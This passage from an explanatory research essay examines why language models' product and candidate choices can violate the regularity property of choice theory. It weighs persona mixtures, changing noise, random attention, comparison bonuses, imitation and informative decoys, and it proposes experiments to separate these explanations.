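Simulations built on rankings have the opposite problem, because they can hide regularity violations. *LLM-SAA* (2026) asks language models to rank products, in some versions on behalf of personas, to help decide which products a shop should stock. If each simulated customer then buys the highest-ranked product in stock, the population is a random-preference model, and stocking one more product can never raise another's share, even if the language model violates regularity whenever it chooses directly. To test for such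 violations, a researcher would have to ask every persona to choose directly from each selection of products.

Simulations can also get a third option's share of choices wrong. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated South Korea's 2017 presidential election with voters based on census data. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo received 0.9% of the simulated vote, compared with 21.4% in the real election. How prominently the prompt presented the third candidate affected the results more than any other factor. If a simulation gives a major candidate almost no votes, removing him from the ballot would reveal little about which candidates he took votes from.

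### From assigned personas to the model's own choices

A regularity violation by a model with an assigned persona shows how the model chooses when given that description. The persona mixture hypothesis is about runs with no description, in which the model might draw very different personas or none. Evidence that a model can play a student and an enthusiast therefore doesn't show that its ordinary answers come from a mixture of the two.

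A researcher could connect the two cases by adding prompts without a persona, like the empty prompts Peng and colleagues used as a benchmark. In the earlier example of noisy personas, a mixture with 60% students chose headphones B 40% of the time, which fell to 38.6% when C joined the list. Suppose the assigned student and enthusiast each choose at their rates in that example, and the model with no persona also chooses B 40% of the time from the shorter list. If adding C raises the model's share for B to 52%, a fixed mixture of these two personas can't explain its answers.

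A match would be less conclusive, because one set of stable utilities with noise could also give 38.6%. If the prediction fails, the model might be using a third persona that the researcher didn't describe. She could add more descriptions, but with many personas and few choice sets, several mixtures would fit the same shares. Offering more lists and measuring each persona more precisely would help. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in one persona's choices between two lists takes about 300 answers per list, so ten personas would need about 6,000 answers.

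## Models of choice that allow regularity violations

The proofs of regularity assume that the mix of personas, the amount of noise and the utilities of the existing options stay the same when an option is added to the list. A violation shows that at least one of these changed, but not which. Several models of choice each relax one of these assumptions and keep a different part of the original explanations.

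### Persona weights that depend on the choice set

Suppose a language model draws one of two personas on every run. The thrifty student always ranks headphones A first, and the hi-fi enthusiast always ranks B first. When the list contains only A and B, the model draws each persona on half the runs, so B's share is 50%. Adding decoy C makes the model draw the enthusiast on 65% of runs, which raises B's share to 65% even though neither persona's ranking has changed. A mixture of personas with stable rankings can therefore violate regularity, but only if the weights on the personas change with the list.

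Manzini and Mariotti (2018), in *Dual random utility maximisation*, study a model of this kind. It has two states, each with its own utilities, and the probabilities of the states may depend on the choice set. They argue that it conveniently represents the attraction, similarity and compromise effects.

With only two fixed rankings, the model can never choose more than two options from one list, and it can never choose a decoy that both personas rank below the target. The 3% of choices that went to C in the headphones data would therefore need a third persona or some noise. But with enough personas, weights that vary freely between lists can fit any set of choice shares. An analyst can include one persona for each option, who ranks it first, and set the weights for each list equal to the observed shares. The hypothesis can be tested only if it also predicts which personas' weights a decoy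 will increase.

*A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) represents attraction and repulsion effects as mixtures in which some weights are negative. The same method could describe the shares in the headphones data by giving the ranking CBA a probability of −12%. However, this probability could not be interpreted as the fraction of runs answered by a persona, because that fraction cannot be negative.

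Some evidence suggests that context can change which preferences a model acts on. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the story suggested pleasure, such as a treat, as when it suggested practicality, such as a routine replacement. Stories attached to earlier purchases in the prompt also shifted a later choice that had no story. A shift from thrifty to quality-minded personas should make choices less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and type of story showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

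The weights would also have to change a great deal in some cases. In the nurse prompt where the target's share rose from near zero to almost 100% when the decoy was added, almost all the weight would have had to move from one persona to the other, unless the target's change of position explains the rise.

A researcher could test for a change in weights with a second question. She lists the headphones, but before asking for a choice, she asks whether a different buyer should take a cheap train ticket or a comfortable one. If the decoy makes the model give quality more weight relative to price, the model should also recommend the comfortable ticket more often. If the decoy only makes B look better beside C, the ticket answers should stay the same. She asks about the tickets first because a model that has already chosen headphones might give a ticket answer consistent with that choice.

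### Noise that depends on the choice set

Another possibility is that the utilities stay the same but the choices become more or less random. With the softmax formula, B's share against A is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / s)),

where the gap is B's utility minus A's and s is the size of the noise. If the gap is 0.4 and s is 1, B's share is 60%. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the gap to 0.8, and raises B's share to 69% before C takes any. If C's utility is 1 below A's, the final shares are 66% for B, 30% for A and 4% for C. B has gained 6 points although no utility has changed. In a language model, the same thing would happen if a longer list doubled all the differences between logits while the temperature stayed the same.

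Reducing noise helps only the option that is already ahead, and adding noise narrows the gap without changing which option leads. A change in noise therefore can't explain the headphones data, in which B trailed A by 40% to 60% and then led by 52% to 45%. If two options start level, a change in noise can't separate them.

Rajput and colleagues found a hint of reduced noise in Jev. Adding an unrelated or random label slightly helped the right answer on average, and a reviewer found that these gains occurred only on texts where Jev already preferred that answer, as expected if noise had fallen. Rajput and colleagues regard this result as exploratory. Reduced noise explains other results less well. On the uncertain banking texts, adding any option other than the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 14–16% of the time. More or less noise can't change which of the original labels is ahead, though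 ordinary variation between calls could have reversed some near-ties.

Their data would allow a more direct test of whether only the noise changes. If so, every pair's log-odds are multiplied by the same number, and a plot of the new log-odds against the old would be a straight line through zero, apart from measurement error. If pairs with the same starting odds move in different directions, something other than noise must have changed.

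If the noise can take any value for any list, the explanation predicts little. Hashidate and Yoshihara similarly criticize additive perturbed utility with costs that vary freely between choice sets, because it allows regularity violations without predicting where they occur. Their own theory avoids this by making the cost depend only on the most generous option in the list.

### Simple scalability

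*Simple scalability* is a broader version of the idea that utilities are stable. It gives every option one number. An option's choice share rises with its own number and falls with the numbers of the other options, but the exact formula may differ between lists of two and lists of three. Si shows that regularity can fail under this condition, using two choosers who each answer half the questions:

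| | Share of x from x and y | Share of x from x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Chooser 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Average | 45% | 55% |

The violation occurs because simple scalability doesn't link the formula for two options to the formula for three. Si presents it as something that can emerge when researchers pool different choosers, but x's share also rises by 10 points for each chooser separately, so pooling isn't the cause. For Chooser 1, the odds of x against y go from 1:4 to 1:2, as they would if the noise had doubled. For Chooser 2, they go from 7:3 to 16:1, as they would if the noise had fallen by about 70%.

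Simple scalability does restrict what happens when one third option replaces another. Suppose a researcher replaces C with F in a list of A, B and C. If F's number is lower than C's, neither A nor B should lose share, and if it is higher, neither should gain any. In an attraction effect, C instead increases B's share, while F, which is worse than A, increases A's.

The map of decoy positions from the hiring experiments shows the attraction pattern. A chooser with one set of utilities and noise that depends on the length of the list can't produce this pattern. A mixture of several such choosers could if they disagreed about which decoy was better, but such disagreement is implausible when the decoys are ordered by years of experience.

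### Random attention

Adding an option can also change which options the model considers, as in the shortlist example from Caliari and Petri. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chooser with one fixed ranking who considers only some of the available options and picks the highest-ranked of those. "Attention" here means which options the chooser considers, not the neural network mechanism of the same name.

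We can restate their example with three pairs of headphones, A, B and C. The model always ranks B above A and A above C. When the list contains only A and B, the model considers both in half the runs and only A in the rest, so B's share is 50%. When C is added, the model considers all three in two thirds of the runs, only A and C in a sixth, and only C in a sixth. B's share rises to 67%, although the ranking hasn't changed, because adding the decoy C makes the model more likely to consider B.

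The model has one restriction, *monotonic attention*: removing an option that the chooser is ignoring can't make her less likely to consider exactly the same group of options. This is like regularity but applies to what she considers instead of what she chooses.

If adding C raises B's share, the chooser must therefore prefer B to C. By monotonic attention, runs in which she ignores C and picks B would be at least as common if C were absent, so they can't explain the rise. The extra choices must come from runs in which she considers C and still picks B. Under this model, only violations of regularity reveal a preference, because inattention can always explain choice shares that satisfy regularity.

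This also gives a test of the model. Suppose adding b to one list raises a's share, adding c to another raises b's, and adding a to a third raises c's. Under the model, the chooser would have to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which no ranking allows. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that choice shares fit their model if and only if there is no such cycle. A researcher could look for cycles in the answers about Apple Watches that Chang and colleagues collected.

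In an earlier attention model by Manzini and Mariotti, the chooser notices each option with a fixed probability, and removing an option never lowers another's share, so regularity holds. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) combines random attention with random rankings. A mixture of personas with fixed weights could therefore violate regularity if the personas sometimes overlook options. A violation wouldn't identify a single ranking, but it would rule out some mixtures. For example, the option that gained share can't be ranked worst in every run. If it were, the language model would choose it only when considering no other option, and that can't become more common when the list grows.

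To test whether attention causes the regularity violation, a researcher could ask the model to write out the price and rating of every pair of headphones before choosing. If the model then considers every option and chooses by a fixed ranking or a fixed mixture of rankings, the violation should disappear. Valkanova and Yordanov's warning didn't test this, because the models could reply only with a letter.

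### Utilities that depend on comparisons

The model may consider every option and still judge B by how it compares with the others. A simple formula adds a bonus to B's utility for each option that it beats on both attributes:

utility of B on the list = own utility + bonus × number of options B dominates.

In the headphones data, a bonus of 0.55 nats explains the change in the odds between A and B. The formula predicts that a second decoy below B would add another 0.55 nats and raise B's share of the choices between A and B to about two thirds. It also predicts that a decoy below A would raise A's share. A system that scores every option separately can't compare options in this way.

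A bonus for dominance fits the map of decoy positions from the hiring experiments better than a change in noise does, and it also fits the agent's written reasoning in the traffic simulation. But it can't explain why an irrelevant topic shifted the odds between Jev's other labels.

Other comparison rules can change which option leads without violating regularity. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proposes a rule based on ranks. On each attribute, the worst of n options gets 1 point, the next worst gets 2, and so on up to n for the best. The rule multiplies these points by the attention paid to the attribute, averages the results over attributes, and divides by the sum of the points from 1 to n. Any remaining probability goes to choosing nothing.

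Suppose attention is 0.8 for sound quality and 1 for price. In the two-option list, B gets 2 points for quality and 1 for price, so its share is (0.8 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (2 × 3), or 43.3%. The table gives the other shares.

| Choice set | A | B | Added option | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 46.7% | 43.3% | – | 10% |
| A, B and decoy C | 31.7% | 36.7% | 21.7% | 10% |
| A, B and extreme option D | 31.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 10% |

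Adding C puts B ahead of A, which Basu Mallik and colleagues count as an attraction effect. But B's own share falls from 43.3% to 36.7%, so regularity holds. Under their formula, adding a third option can never raise the share of either original option. On longer lists, the formula can violate regularity, but only in favour of weak options. With full attention, for example, the worst of three options gets 16.7%, and its share rises to 20% when an even worse option is added.

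The rule can't produce a compromise effect as Basu Mallik and colleagues use the term, where the middle option becomes the most popular. When D is on the list, B's share is the average of A's and D's whatever the attention weights, so B can never beat both. By the looser measure that compares B only with A, this example shows a small compromise effect, because adding D raises B from 93 choices for every 100 of A to 95.

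The rule therefore can't explain why the target's own share rose in the recruiting and product experiments with GPT-4. It also predicts too large a share for dominated options. It predicts 21.7% for C here, whereas the decoy in Simonson's beer experiment received 2%.

The same paper has a second rule, which rewards an option only for attributes on which it is the best available. This rule satisfies regularity as long as the same attributes matter, but violates it if the added option changes which ones do. In one example, the target's share rises from 18% to 54% when the decoy is added and one relevant attribute replaces another.

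### Imitation of human choices

A language model might also produce decoy effects because it learned from text about people who are influenced by decoys. This would explain where the pattern comes from but leave open how the model produces it, which could be through comparisons, attention or any of the other mechanisms. Imitation is an alternative to those mechanisms only if they have some other origin, such as training that rewards clear reasons.

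A mixture of personas with fixed weights could still explain regularity violations if the model imitates human responses to decoys. The proof that such mixtures satisfy regularity assumes that every persona does. If the student and the enthusiast each respond to decoys as people often do, the mixture can too. The violation would then appear in the answers from each assigned persona as well as in the pooled answers.

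The closest evidence comes from *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), which tested how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B respond to reports of human choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. They accepted the fixed payment more often when it was in the currency people preferred. When the fixed payment was also 10 units, the human preference determined the choice in 37.5% of sessions. This fell to 17% when accepting the fixed payment meant giving up half the expected value.

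In a second experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about choices that gave no logical evidence of a preference for either currency, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. The models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, which they call illogical mimicry. But the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently" and presented these choices as the details of that difference. A human reader might reasonably conclude that people prefer Tenits, even though the choices don't prove it.

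Two more experiments concerned *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Models given text about loss-averse people rejected more lotteries than models given text about people who sought gains. The number of people described, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains without an abstract, 1.79 times with an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times with one that reported almost none. Calling the behaviour a bias didn't prevent the models from copying it. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the text provided, so some of this effect may come from following that instruction.

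None of these experiments used decoys. They also put the human choices in the prompt, while the imitation account concerns choices in the training text. Other evidence is mixed. The pretrained models in the product experiments had also learned from human text but had no significant positive decoy scores, and the digital twins showed no attraction effect, although neither test could easily have detected an effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* also suggests that a model that imitates what people choose may not weigh the options as they do.

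A stronger test would be to train one small model on stories in which decoys make people choose the target, and another on matching stories in which decoys make people avoid it. If imitation explains the effect, the two models should respond to new decoys in opposite ways.

### When the added option carries information

A changed choice isn't necessarily irrational. A model that shops for a user has to guess what the user values, and the list may help it guess. Suppose half of all users care mainly about price and half mainly about sound. If C would appear on the lists of 26% of the sound-minded users and 14% of the thrifty ones, seeing C raises the probability that this user is sound-minded from 50% to

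0.5 × 26% / (0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 14%) = 65%.

If the model recommends B with that probability, B's share rises from 50% to 65%. The numbers are the same as for the changing persona weights, but they describe the model's beliefs about the user rather than the persona that answers. A model that always recommended the option most likely to suit the user would go from a tie to recommending B every time.

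The added option can also give the chooser information about the other options. Si summarizes a model by the economist Paulo Natenzon in which a chooser learns about the options from imperfect signals, and learns more when two options are easy to compare. Suppose the chooser knows only that the qualities of three products, A, B and C, are independent draws from the same normal distribution. If she then learns only that B is better than C, B's expected quality rises to 0.56 standard deviations above the average, while A's stays at the average, so she should choose B over A.

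In both cases, the chooser consistently follows one goal and still violates regularity. Predicting choices from fixed utilities for the listed products remains a problem, but a regularity violation alone doesn't show that the model has made a mistake.

In some prompts, an added option gives the model little information about anyone's preferences. Valkanova and Yordanov told the models that the two qualifications were equally important, so the decoy added little information about what the employer valued, yet it still raised the target's share. The Apple Watch prompt had no user whose preferences the models could infer, and both models still failed the random-utility test, though that test doesn't show whether decoys were responsible. The currency experiments also suggest that models don't always distinguish informative from uninformative evidence, although the prompt's wording weakens that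 conclusion.

A direct test would be to tell the model that a computer picked the products at random from a catalogue, and to state exactly how the user trades price against quality. C then carries no information about the user. If adding C still makes the model more likely to choose B, the model's beliefs about the user can't reasonably explain it.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

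The table gives the predictions of the simplest form of each explanation. A researcher can separate any two explanations with an experiment for which their predictions differ. "Comparisons" includes changes in attention, which the researcher can then test by making the model write out every option's details.

| Experiment | Persona weights | Noise | Comparisons | Imitation | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
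| Put the decoy below the option that is behind | Target may take the lead | Target can't take the lead | Target may take the lead | Target may take the lead | Target may take the lead |
| Ask about a different buyer's train ticket, with answers that normally split evenly | More comfortable tickets | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Say that a computer picked the list at random, and state the user's trade-off | Target still gains | Target still gains if ahead | Target still gains | Target still gains | No gain |
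| Train on stories in which decoys make people avoid the target | Target still gains | Target still gains if ahead | Target still gains | Target loses | Target still gains |

More than one explanation may be true. If B gains 12 points normally but only 5 when a computer picks the list, information may explain 7 of the 12 points and something else the remaining 5. The researcher would then repeat the remaining experiments with the computer-picked list.

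The ticket experiment may need more answers than the original choice, because a persona only partly determines which ticket the model recommends. Suppose the enthusiast recommends the comfortable ticket 80% of the time and the student 20%. If the enthusiast's weight rises from 50% to 65%, the comfortable ticket's share rises from 50% to 59%. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 375 answers with each list to detect that rise, compared with about 130 to detect the rise in B's share from 50% to 65%.
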